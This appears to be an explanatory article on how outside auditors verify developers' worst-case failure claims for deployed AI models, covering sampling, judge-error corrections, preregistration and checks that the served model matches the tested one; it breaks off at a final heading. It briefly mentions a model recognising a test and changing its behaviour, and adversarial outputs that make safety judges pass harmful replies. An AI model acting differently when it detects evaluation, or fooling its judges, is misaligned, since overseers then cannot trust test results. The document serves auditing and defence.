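# Third-party verification of worst-case performance bounds for deployed AI models

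## What a worst-case claim says and who checks it

In third-party verification of worst-case performance bounds, someone other than the developer checks the developer's claim that its deployed AI model fails no more often, or no more severely, than a stated limit. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available for real use by customers or its own staff. Most of these models are large language models, which reply to a text prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities computed from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next.

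A failure is an output or action of a kind that the developer describes as rare or absent, such as dangerous medical advice or a leaked password. The judge that determines which outputs count as failures may be a person, a written rule or another model. The claimed bound is the developer's stated limit on failures, together with the inputs and conditions it covers.

The case for an outside checker rests mostly on incentives, because the developer that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also earns money from releasing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. It also points to groupthink, and to how little outsiders can learn from published material, which rarely gives exact test conditions or reveals whether the company withheld bad results.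 Several contributors to the paper work at organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the conclusion. But outside testing also has a track record, since government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed. Verifying a claimed bound is harder than finding problems, because the auditor has to establish that the problems stay below a limit.

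### Three claims under one name

Developers and researchers use "worst-case" for at least three different claims, and good evidence for one can be worthless for another.

The strictest claim is an every-input claim, which in its pure form means that no permitted input ever produces a failure. Because replies are random, a developer may prefer a softer form, in which no input has an elicitation probability above some limit. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability as the chance that one fixed input produces the behaviour when the model's output is sampled. The direct way to estimate it is to send the same prompt many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. This takes a lot of computation, so for most of their experiments Jones and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful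 output or to a keyword in it. They found that many prompts, including some that the model usually refuses, have a small but non-zero elicitation probability, for instance below 1 percent. An every-input claim applies equally to all permitted prompts, however common they are, including those that nobody has typed yet.

A group claim is that a model does not fail too often on any sizeable group of inputs. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) formalizes this. The auditor picks attributes that matter, such as age, race or prompt length, and a minimum group size α, as a share of all inputs. The claim then bounds the highest average error over any group, defined by those attributes, that makes up at least α of the inputs. Nobody has to list the groups in advance. The auditor estimates the average error for each combination of attributes, ranks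 the combinations from worst to best, and averages over the worst α share. The paper's example is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Looking at age and race together revealed significant variation in its errors across patients that neither attribute revealed alone. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over, the researchers would set α at 5 percent, the share of the smallest such group in their data.

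In practice, failures cluster on certain inputs. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that, in a clinical benchmark, each of the 15 worst questions produced high-risk errors in more than half of 34 models, and the worst question did so in 33. An average over the whole benchmark would not show this clustering.

A traffic claim states an upper bound on how often a model fails in real use. The bound depends on the input distribution, which is how likely different inputs are to reach the model. OpenAI estimates such failure rates before release by taking recent conversations, deleting the old model's reply and having the new model write a new one (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

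An average failure rate can serve as a worst-case bound because, at large scale, even a very low rate can make at least one failure likely. If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10 million gives a 63 percent chance of at least one failure each day. To bring that chance under 1 percent, the developer needs a rate of about 1 in a billion. OpenAI puts the limit of its own method at behaviours that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages, which is thousands of times too coarse. When a single failure would be catastrophic, the risk therefore depends on a rate far too low for an ordinary test to measure.

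### A medical assistant and two claims about it

Suppose a developer runs a medical-information assistant that handles 10 million conversations a day. That volume is plausible, since Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. The developer makes two claims.

- Claim A: the assistant gives dangerous dosage advice in at most 1 conversation in 10,000.
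- Claim B: no user-written prompt produces such advice with probability above 1 percent.

Claim A is a traffic claim, and it would still be true if the assistant gave dangerous dosage advice to a thousand people a day. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure probability, and ten million times 1 in 10,000 is 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to turn a failure probability measured in tests into a number of failures in deployment.

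Claim B is an every-input claim, and neither claim implies the other. Take each conversation to consist of one prompt and one reply. Imagine that one particular wording of an insulin question gets a dangerous answer every time, that 500 people a day use that wording, and that the assistant never fails otherwise. The failure rate is 1 in 20,000, so Claim A holds with room to spare, while Claim B is off by a factor of 100. Now imagine that every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.5 percent. Claim B holds. The assistant produces 50,000 failures a day, fifty times what Claim A permits. (Claim B does put some limit on traffic, since no mixture of prompts can fail more often than the worst of them. That limit is 1 in 100, a hundred times looser than Claim A.)

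Claim A also guarantees little to any particular group of users. If the overall failure rate is at most r, the model can still fail at a rate of r/α for a group that makes up a share α of the traffic. Under Claim A, the model can fail in 1 percent of conversations for a group with 1 percent of the traffic, and in 10 percent for a group with 0.1 percent. For a group with 1,000 conversations a day, it can fail in every one.

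Models' answers to dosage questions are lopsided in this way. For *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 prompts in which a caregiver reports a diabetic child's high blood sugar and asks what to do right now. They counted a potential safety failure when the model advised an immediate dose of insulin without an adequate warning about insulin still active from an earlier dose, since stacking doses can push blood sugar dangerously low. The failure rate ranged from 34.2 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98 percent for the ChatGPT chat interface, which they tested on only 50 of the prompts. When the prompt mentioned a recent dose or meal, these failures were very rare in all four models they tested with that context.

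The failure rate therefore depends heavily on which version of the question people ask. If the imaginary assistant failed on 34.2 percent of the bare questions, it would reach Claim A's limit with about 2,900 such conversations a day, or 0.03 percent of its traffic. The prompts in the study were synthetic, and Healey and colleagues acknowledge that real caregivers may ask differently. An auditor of Claim A would have to find out how caregivers ask, while for Claim B it would be enough that somebody could ask the bare question.

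### Showing a failure and ruling failures out

Refuting a claim is usually much easier than confirming it. If a developer claims that no prompt ever yields dangerous dosage advice, an auditor needs only one prompt that does, and anyone with access to the model can rerun it. Claim B takes a little more work to refute, because one dangerous reply shows only that the elicitation probability is above zero. The auditor has to send the same prompt many times, perhaps 1,000. A true probability of 1 percent would give about 10 dangerous replies, so 50 would refute Claim B. They would not refute Claim A, since hardly anybody may use that prompt. To refute Claim A, the auditor has to count dangerous replies across the model's traffic.

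A null result, meaning a test or search that found no failure, does not confirm a worst-case claim, because the model could still fail on an input the auditor did not try. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same point about tests of a model's capabilities. In one of its cases, a low score reflected the testers' effort rather than the limit of the model's ability. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities in a cybersecurity benchmark, but when other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

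*Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) shows that even with the model's full description, an auditor is unlikely to have a general method that does better than trying prompts. Feng and Stiller study leaks of a protected secret. They fix the model, the judge and a maximum prompt length, and first consider models that always give the same reply to the same prompt. Checking a supplied leak is easy, since the auditor only has to run the prompt and look at the result. Deciding whether any leak exists is NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a prompt that leaks the secret, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one. Certifying that no leak exists is co-NP-complete, so even a correct answer may have no short evidence to support it, unless the classes NP and co-NP are the same, which most complexity theorists doubt.

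The proof turns any logical formula into a model that prints the secret exactly when the prompt spells out values that make the formula true. Finding a leak then means solving the formula, and certifying the model means proving that the formula has no solution. For models that reply at random, with a limit like the 1 percent in Claim B, certification is harder still on the standard assumptions, because the auditor must also work out what share of the random draws fails for each prompt.

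This result is about the class of all possible models and does not show that any particular model resists certification. Feng and Stiller identify restricted designs for which a fast method exists. They also note that a trusted filter that replaces every output the judge would flag immediately gives a guarantee. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. With N permitted prompts and a model that could behave in any way, the auditor has to try all N, because the last one might be the one that produces a leak.

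Feng and Stiller measured how much a partial test can miss. They trained fictitious 16-character secrets into two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and trained the models to refuse requests for them. For each secret, they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four ingredients, such as the role the user claims and the form of output requested. They ran every prompt, so they knew which ones leaked the secret. Of 48 pairings of a secret with a trained model, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. An auditor who picked 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would miss every leak in an expected 41.06 percent of those 30 pairings, or about 12 of them.

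Most of the misses came from 13 pairings in which seven or fewer prompts leaked. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor must try 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Favouring kinds of prompt that had already leaked did not improve detection (it typically missed 43 percent), because the auditor must find a first leak before knowing which kinds to favour. If 256 random prompts produce no leaks, the full set could still contain as many as 46 leaking prompts, at 95 percent confidence.

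The experiment used planted secrets and two fairly small models, so the 41 percent figure should not be applied to medical advice or any other setting. An auditor can almost never obtain such a figure for a real product, because nobody can run every prompt a user might write.

### Which side of the truth each kind of evidence bounds

Every worst-case claim is about a true worst-case failure level that nobody knows exactly. For Claim B, it is the highest elicitation probability of any user-written prompt. A lower bound is a number the true level has been shown to reach or exceed, and an upper bound is a number it has been shown not to exceed. A lower bound above 1 percent refutes Claim B, and an upper bound of 1 percent or less confirms it. If the worst prompt found so far produces a failure 0.3 percent of the time, and the best available proof shows only that the true level is at most 40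 percent, the claim is undecided. The gap is the difference between these two bounds.

Searching for bad inputs, by hand or with an automated attacker, gives a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Failing to find any doesn't establish an upper bound. Even a successful search usually doesn't show how often such inputs occur in real traffic. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) observes that automated attackers drift towards prompts that work, so their results don't show how probable those prompts were to begin with.

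Random sampling gives upper and lower bounds on a rate, but only at a confidence level, which is how often the procedure would give correct bounds if the auditor repeated it. The rate is an average over whatever the auditor sampled. Random conversations provide evidence about Claim A, while repeated replies to a single prompt provide evidence only about that prompt's elicitation probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that safety tests have concentrated on finding bad inputs and neglected rare bad outputs from inputs that look safe.

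When failures are rare, sampling tends to give a useless lower bound on their probability. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to one prompt at a setting that made the model's choices less random, saw no harmful reply, and got a lower bound of zero. Their alternative method searches for harmful replies directly and adds up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. Counting any harmful replies the search missed could only raise the total, so the sum is a lower bound that needs no confidence level.

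Only a proof can establish an upper bound for a claim about every input. A proof can serve as a certificate, meaning evidence for the bound that a sceptic can check without trusting whoever produced it. The crudest proof is to test every input, as Feng and Stiller did for the 18 pairings that never leaked. The result holds only for the exact conditions of the test. When they ran the same prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, one of the 18 pairings leaked.

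## Writing the claim so that a test can refute it

If changing the batch size can produce a leak where a test had found none, the claim should state the test conditions. The auditor therefore starts by rewriting the developer's claim so that it can be read only one way.

Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarizes patient records for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000" (a hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up). The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company replied that it had stated its rate accurately, Legal Newsline reported. The phrase cannot settle the dispute because it does not specify what counts as severe, who decides, or what unit the 100,000 refers to. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*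 reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. The claim allows about 54 severe errors among them if the unit is a summary, but about 1,080 if the unit is a sentence and each summary has 20 sentences. The 2024 settlement, which McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement* describes, requires Pieces to disclose what such a metric means and how the company calculates it, or to hire an independent auditor.

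### Filling in the blanks

A testable claim has seven blanks. Here is one way to fill them for the imaginary medical assistant.

| Blank | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | Release 12, with the standing instructions, filters and randomness settings that customers get | The same |
| Inputs covered | All conversations in the public app from 1 to 30 September, with equal weight | Any first message of up to 2,000 characters, whether a person or a program composed it |
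| Behaviour counted | At least one reply that recommends more than the maximum dose in a named drug reference for the patient described | One reply of that kind |
| Judge | Two pharmacists, and a third to settle disagreements | The same |
| Limit | 1 conversation in 10,000 | Elicitation probability of 1 percent for every prompt |
| Confidence level | 95 percent | 99 percent, on fresh replies to the suspect prompt |
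| Attacker's access and budget | Only the attackers already present in the traffic | Black-box access, 1 million queries, 30 days |

A vague version of Claim A would be "our assistant gives dangerous dosage advice in fewer than 1 case in 10,000." Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 conversations and finds 50 that contain one dangerous reply each, which is five times the limit. The developer can answer that a "case" is a reply and that each conversation has ten of them, which lowers the rate to 1 in 20,000. Or it can say that the auditor tested last month's version, or that the advice was not dangerous because no patient followed it. A vague Claim B ("users cannot get dangerous dosage advice") is just as hard to refute, because the developer can always say that no real user would write the prompt that worked.

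Filling a blank can also exclude failures that matter. The table's definition of behaviour would miss many of the insulin failures that Healey and colleagues counted, where the dose might have been normal and the danger came from a missing warning.

The confidence level in Claim B applies to fresh replies because an auditor who tries thousands of prompts and keeps the one with the most dangerous replies has partly selected for luck. The count that refutes the claim therefore has to come from new replies to that prompt. Claim B covers every prompt, so the attacker's budget only describes how hard the auditor looked. A developer may prefer to make the weaker promise that an attacker with 1 million queries will not find a bad prompt, in which case the budget has to be part of the claim's wording.

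### Writing the inputs as a program

"Inputs covered" is often the hardest blank to fill before release, when there is no user traffic to cite. A list of topics does not specify how often each one comes up. A probabilistic specification solves this by defining the input distribution as a program that generates random inputs. The claim then bounds the probability that the model fails on an input the program generates. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such specifications.

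A Lumos program starts from a graph, a set of items with links between them. In one example, the items are questions that invite harmful answers, and links join questions with similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, then a question linked to the first, then an unused question linked to the second. It asks the model all three in order in one conversation, and a judge checks each reply. The run counts as a success only if the judge finds all three replies safe. A command at the top of the program sets the confidence level, the number of runs and the statistical method. A command at the bottom passes each run's result to that method, which returns an interval for the probability of success.

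For Claim A, a program might generate questions by randomly choosing a drug, then a patient's age and condition, then a wording, with weights taken from pharmacy records. A critic who thinks it generates too few questions about children can change one weight and rerun it. The resulting bound holds only for the program's conversations, which may differ from real traffic.

The statistical guarantee also requires the runs to be independent and to follow the same probability distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that the judge and any other outside tool keep no memory between runs and stay unchanged during the test. A judge that can see its earlier verdicts breaks the guarantee, and so does a hosted model that its vendor updates partway through the test.

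In one set of tests, Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated driving scenes to Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images, and asked whether a right turn was possible. With 200 scenes per condition and 95 percent confidence, the failure rate was between 12 and 22 percent in clear weather and between 90 and 97 percent in heavy rain. A claim about "right turns" that left out the weather would have hidden this difference. The researchers call the answers in the rain unsafe, but the correct answer in these scenes was always yes, so the model was typically overcautious and rejected a turn that was possible. An auditor who had defined failure as "advises a dangerous manoeuvre" would have counted few, if any, of these failures.

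The generation settings matter as much as the inputs. In a privacy test, Chaudhary and colleagues put random manipulative instructions in front of a request for someone's email address. When they drew one reply per prompt at the default settings, the interval for Qwen-3 4B's leak probability was 1 to 6 percent. A tool that bounds the probability over every reply the model could generate gave an average interval of 24 to 48 percent.

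### Correcting for the judge's errors

Chaudhary and colleagues leave the judge's accuracy outside their guarantee. For rare failures that is a large omission. A judge can flag an acceptable conversation (a false alarm) or pass a real failure (a miss). Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who estimate how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the site's rules, use a standard formula to link what the judge reports to the truth:

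flagged rate = (1 − m) × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true failure rate, m is the share of failures the judge misses, and f is the share of acceptable items it flags.

If 100,000 conversations contain 10 real failures, which is exactly Claim A's limit, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent will wrongly flag about 100 of the other 99,990. Even if it also catches all 10 real failures, it will report about 110, and an auditor who relied on that count would reject a true claim. False alarms distort the count less when failures are common, but the distortion is still visible at ordinary rates. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a classifier flagged 26 of 1,000 job advertisements as offering remote work. Nine of the 26 did not offer it, although the classifier's false-alarm rate was only 0.9 percent.

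Misses affect the measured failure rate less than false alarms do. A judge that misses 20 percent of failures catches 8 of the 10, so the auditor has to divide any upper bound on the rate of caught failures by 0.8, which raises it by a quarter. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their judge to minimize false alarms, as long as it still catches enough violations. For a safety claim, though, misses are the more dangerous error, because they make a model look safer than it is.

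With both error rates in hand, the auditor can turn the formula round:

θ = (flagged rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Dobi and colleagues apply this correction when the false-alarm rate, f, exceeds about a tenth of the flagged rate. In the example above, f is about nine-tenths of the flagged rate, which makes the corrected result very sensitive to errors in f. With a flagged rate of 0.11 percent, the model fails in 1 conversation in 10,000 if f is 0.1 percent, but in 2 in 10,000 if f is 0.09 percent, which violates Claim A. The auditor would need human labels for about 1.5 million acceptable conversations to estimate f to within 0.005 percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

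It is far cheaper to have pharmacists read all 110 flagged conversations and throw out the false alarms. That leaves the misses. The auditor can estimate the miss rate by giving the judge failures that people have already identified. Suppose it catches 80 out of 100. Allowing for chance, the auditor can be 97.5 percent confident that it catches at least 71 percent, which raises the upper bound by 41 percent instead of 25. (The other 2.5 percent of permitted error goes to the count of failures, so that the final bound holds with 95 percent confidence.)

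This works only if the known failures resemble the real ones. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as the style of a model's output could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. If a judge's miss rate rose from 20 to 44 percent, the auditor would have to set the bound 79 percent above its uncorrected value. Attacks on the judge through the model's output made some judges pass every harmful reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges performed close to chance on the outputs of adversarial attacks, which an auditor of Claim B would be examining. Performance also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges were generally poor at spotting safety problems in regulated advice such as finance, and better with explicit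 harms such as violence. Dosage advice is probably closer to finance than to violence.

### Combining a model judge with a few human labels

Several recent methods combine a large set of model-judged replies with a small set that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction above and widens the confidence interval to reflect uncertainty in both sets. The paper simulates a judge that recognizes 90 percent of correct answers and 70 percent of incorrect ones, with 1,000 judged replies and 200 human labels. The corrected 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time, while intervals from the uncorrected verdicts almost never did.

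An auditor may still get a better estimate from human labels alone than from using them to correct a judge. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried would have beaten human labelling alone for the same number of labels. Their formula implies that a judge must be much more accurate when failures are rare. At Claim A's limit, a judge that is equally accurate on failures and acceptable replies would have to be right 99.99 percent of the time before correcting it worked better than human labelling alone.

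The correction can also produce intervals too wide to use. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports experiments on human preferences in which the correction's 90 percent intervals had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's average by the average difference between human and judge labels, reduced the widths to 0.35 to 0.44. But Lee and colleagues show that this method becomes biased when failures are more common in the human-labelled set than in the test set. Auditors of rare failures usually want such a human-labelled set, because a random one would contain almost no failures.

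In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a pass-or-fail test. They convert the limit on true failures into a limit on how often the judge flags an output, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. For a judge with 0.1 percent false alarms and 20 percent misses, Claim A's limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 10.8 flags in 10,000 before that allowance. The test is meant to keep the chance of certifying a bad model to at most 5 percent, but the guarantee includes an error term that shrinks only as the number of human-labelled failures grows. Their main simulation used a limit of 25 percent and 100 human labels. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, labelling 10,000 random outputs would yield about one failure, and they acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

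Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. This cut the average squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9 percent, or about 30 percent when they also grouped replies by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels. The method accepts some bias in return, so it suits someone who wants a good estimate better than an auditor who needs a limit that the true failure rate will rarely exceed.

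### Fixing the plan before the test

A model that fails at twice Claim A's limit has a 14 percent chance of getting through 10,000 conversations without a failure. If the developer can run the test five times on fresh conversations and report only the best result, the chance of reporting no failures rises to 52 percent. Stopping as soon as the results look good has a similar effect. So does excluding failures afterward because the questions were "unrealistic", since at these rates the verdict can depend on three or four conversations. The limit, the stopping rule, the grounds for excluding a conversation and the choice of judge must therefore be recorded before anyone sees a result. Feng and colleagues warn that an auditor who picks the judge using the same human labels that later calibrate it will certify too many bad models.

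*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its datasets, 11 model configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026, before the models it would test existed. It used the first eligible release, which turned out to be Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test and treated five later models as exploratory.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires a developer to state what result would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party suits an auditor whose test prompts must stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds the access level and the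 criteria for selecting or excluding tasks.

### Who sets the limit, and who narrows the claim

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems by random sampling. It argues that a public authority, rather than the developer, should set the acceptable failure rate in advance, because engineering cannot determine how much harm is tolerable. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in exchange for mobility. Their model is aviation, where a catastrophic failure is allowed at most once in a billion flight hours.

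The argument for having an authority set the limit instead of the developer is strong, because a developer would find a loose limit easier to meet. The argument for copying aviation's number is weaker, because a limit that nobody can test is little better than a vague promise. One failure per billion conversations would mean one every 100 days for the medical assistant, which is far too rare for OpenAI's replay of recent conversations to measure.

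Even with a fixed limit, the developer can make a claim true by reducing the range of inputs it covers. Levy and Perl allow a version of this, which they call domain narrowing. When their statistical assumptions fail for some inputs, the auditor certifies the rest and marks the uncertified part. With the insulin questions, a developer could limit its claim to those that mention a recent dose or meal and pass the test honestly, but the claim would exclude parents whose questions mention neither.

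The auditor can calculate what a narrowed claim guarantees for the whole app. If Claim A covers only 90 percent of conversations, the assistant could fail in all the others, so the bound on the app's overall failure rate is just over 10 percent. Narrowing is reasonable when the product enforces the boundary, for instance by sending every question about a child's insulin to a pharmacist. Levy and Perl call for a check during use that detects inputs outside the certified range. Without one, the assistant still answers the parent with the bare question, and no bound applies to that answer.

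## Making sure the tested model is the deployed one

To be testable, a claim must specify the system version and settings. Even then, a flawless test will not show how the product performs if the auditor is given access to a different system from the one customers use.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a provider can save money without changing the product's name. It can send requests to a smaller model when its servers are busy, store the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision, cut off long conversations, shorten the model's hidden reasoning or reuse a cached answer to a similar question. Customers cannot detect any of this from the replies alone if it happens rarely enough. For a safety claim, the filters, the tools and the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation) matter as much as the weights.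 A developer could also recognise the auditor's account and give it more careful settings. (A model that recognises a test and changes its own behaviour is a separate problem, because the weights and settings are then the right ones.)

Suppose an auditor finds that release 12 of the medical assistant fails in 1 conversation in 20,000, half the rate that Claim A allows. If the developer sends 10 percent of its traffic to a smaller model that fails in 1 conversation in 500, the whole app fails in about 2.5 conversations in 10,000, and Claim A is false. As with a narrowed claim, an untested system might fail every time, so to confirm Claim A the auditor also has to show that less than 1 in 10,000 of the traffic goes to another system.

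### Levels of access

Black-box access is enough for random sampling and for attacks that adapt to the model's replies. It does not reveal the input distribution, so an auditor of Claim A also needs conversation logs or a sample of them.

Some developers also reveal token probabilities, the chances that the model assigns to each possible next token. The auditor can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful reply to get the probability of the whole reply. This takes one calculation even for a reply with a probability of one in a billion, which would take about a billion samples to observe. Methods for estimating very rare failures often depend on this calculation, as do the exact lower bounds of Nazeri and colleagues.

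With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing a reply). The auditor can then calculate which changes to a prompt would make a failure more likely, attempt a mathematical proof that covers every input, or look for internal signs that the model treats tests differently.

Auditors can use training records and staff interviews to check things that are hard to determine from the weights, such as whether the developer trained the model on the test questions, or who can change the system prompt after release. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see governance records and compute allocation, in whatever detail suits the audit. Compute records could show, for example, that a company runs too few chips to serve the advertised model to all its customers. The paper suggests protecting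 trade secrets with measures such as showing some material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

Deep access does not by itself establish identity. An auditor can study a set of weights for months while the company's servers run another.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's claims.

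- AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, relies heavily on information from the company. Its conclusions are mainly about one particular system.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. It also covers risks from the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes.
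- AAL-4 is strict enough to rule out any significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends AAL-1 now as a baseline for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organizationally feasible, and recommends research funding and pilot audits to make them feasible.

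An auditor who takes the company's word about which model it supplied can conclude only that the bound holds if that model is the deployed one. To drop that condition, the auditor needs evidence of the model's identity that the company could not have faked.

### Comparing replies with a reference copy

The easiest way to gather evidence that a service runs the tested model is to send the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then compare the replies. The comparison has to be statistical because, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, hosted models can give different replies to the same prompt even when set to always choose the most probable token.

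A statistical test can easily flag an honest provider for swapping models, because the provider may legitimately change the system prompt or switch off the model's reasoning without changing the model. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in services that sell coding agents, which are models that read, edit and run code. They ran Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, in nine legitimate configurations and applied six published tests that compare a service with a single reference configuration. Every test wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration, and three flagged it in every audit when reasoning was off.

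Collecting more data makes false accusations more common, because the differences between configurations are real and a larger sample makes them easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues compared their own measurements of open models with only the default configuration, the average false-accusation rate rose from 23.7 to 37.0 percent as they quadrupled the audit's size. A wider margin doesn't solve the problem either. With a margin wide enough to pass all nine configurations, only 26.3 percent of audits of substitutes detected the substitution, since some substitutes behave more like the default model than the honest variants do.

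CertClaim, their alternative, writes the permitted configurations into the claim:

1. The auditor lists the configurations, six to nine in the experiments, and runs the genuine model on coding tasks in each.
2. The auditor gives similar tasks to the service and scores several features of the results, such as how the agent moves between editing and testing. Separate probe questions provide further scores.
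3. For each configuration, a program pools the service's scores with the genuine model's and shuffles them 1,999 times. It counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones did. If they rarely do, the service probably isn't running that configuration.
4. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if the combined evidence rules out every configuration at the 5 percent level.

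An honest provider is running one of the listed configurations. For that configuration, the service's scores and the genuine model's are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probability of the data. The real grouping is no more likely to look extreme than a random shuffle, so the test rules out the true configuration at most 5 percent of the time. A false accusation requires ruling out every listed configuration, including the true one, so its probability is also at most 5 percent, however large the audit. The guarantee fails if the provider changes configuration during the audit or uses an unlisted legitimate one.

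Across 18 experimental settings, CertClaim's false accusation rate was consistent with the 5 percent limit. When the researchers set the threshold to accuse 1 percent of honest services, it detected the substitute in an average of 97 percent of audits of substituted models. It did worst on substitutes that blended the claimed model's weights with those of a sibling. When the researchers blended Devstral-Small, another open model, with its predecessor and the predecessor made up a quarter or less of the blend, the agent's behaviour changed less than it did under permitted changes of settings.

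For a closed model, the genuine replies in this method come from the developer's own service. That works for a customer who suspects a reseller, but an auditor of the developer would be comparing the service with itself. The auditor can instead use the system it tested as the reference and collect the second set of replies through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot trace to the auditor. A pass means only that the auditor found no difference. If 1 percent of sessions go to a substitute model, an auditor who opens 100 sessions has a 37 percent chance of never reaching it. Two settings of the same model can also have different failure rates. If the list of allowed configurations lets the medical assistant run with reasoning off, the auditor has to test its dosage advice that way as well.

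An auditor who holds the weights can make a much closer comparison. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider attaches a compact summary of the model's internal activations to each reply. The auditor reruns the prompt and checks whether the summaries match, with some allowance for rounding. Song points out that such checks also require the full prompt, including any hidden part, and sometimes the random seed that determined which tokens the model chose. Customers of a closed model have none of these, but a white-box auditor could ask for all of them.

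### Attestation by secure hardware

Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. To identify the model, the approved software must check the hash of the weights before it loads them. The user's encrypted connection must also end inside the server that produced the signature, because otherwise the developer could show the auditor a server running the approved software and send customers to a different one.

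Anthropic and Pattern Labs have described a related design, Confidential Inference, in which encrypted data are readable only inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy. They designed it to protect users' data and the model's weights from theft. An audit is harder because the party that might cheat has physical access to the servers. Nvidia's declared protection for its H100, a widely used AI chip, excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a web page by the company noze. Song adds that the auditor must trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and that the approach does not extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium.

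### Proving which model wrote a reply

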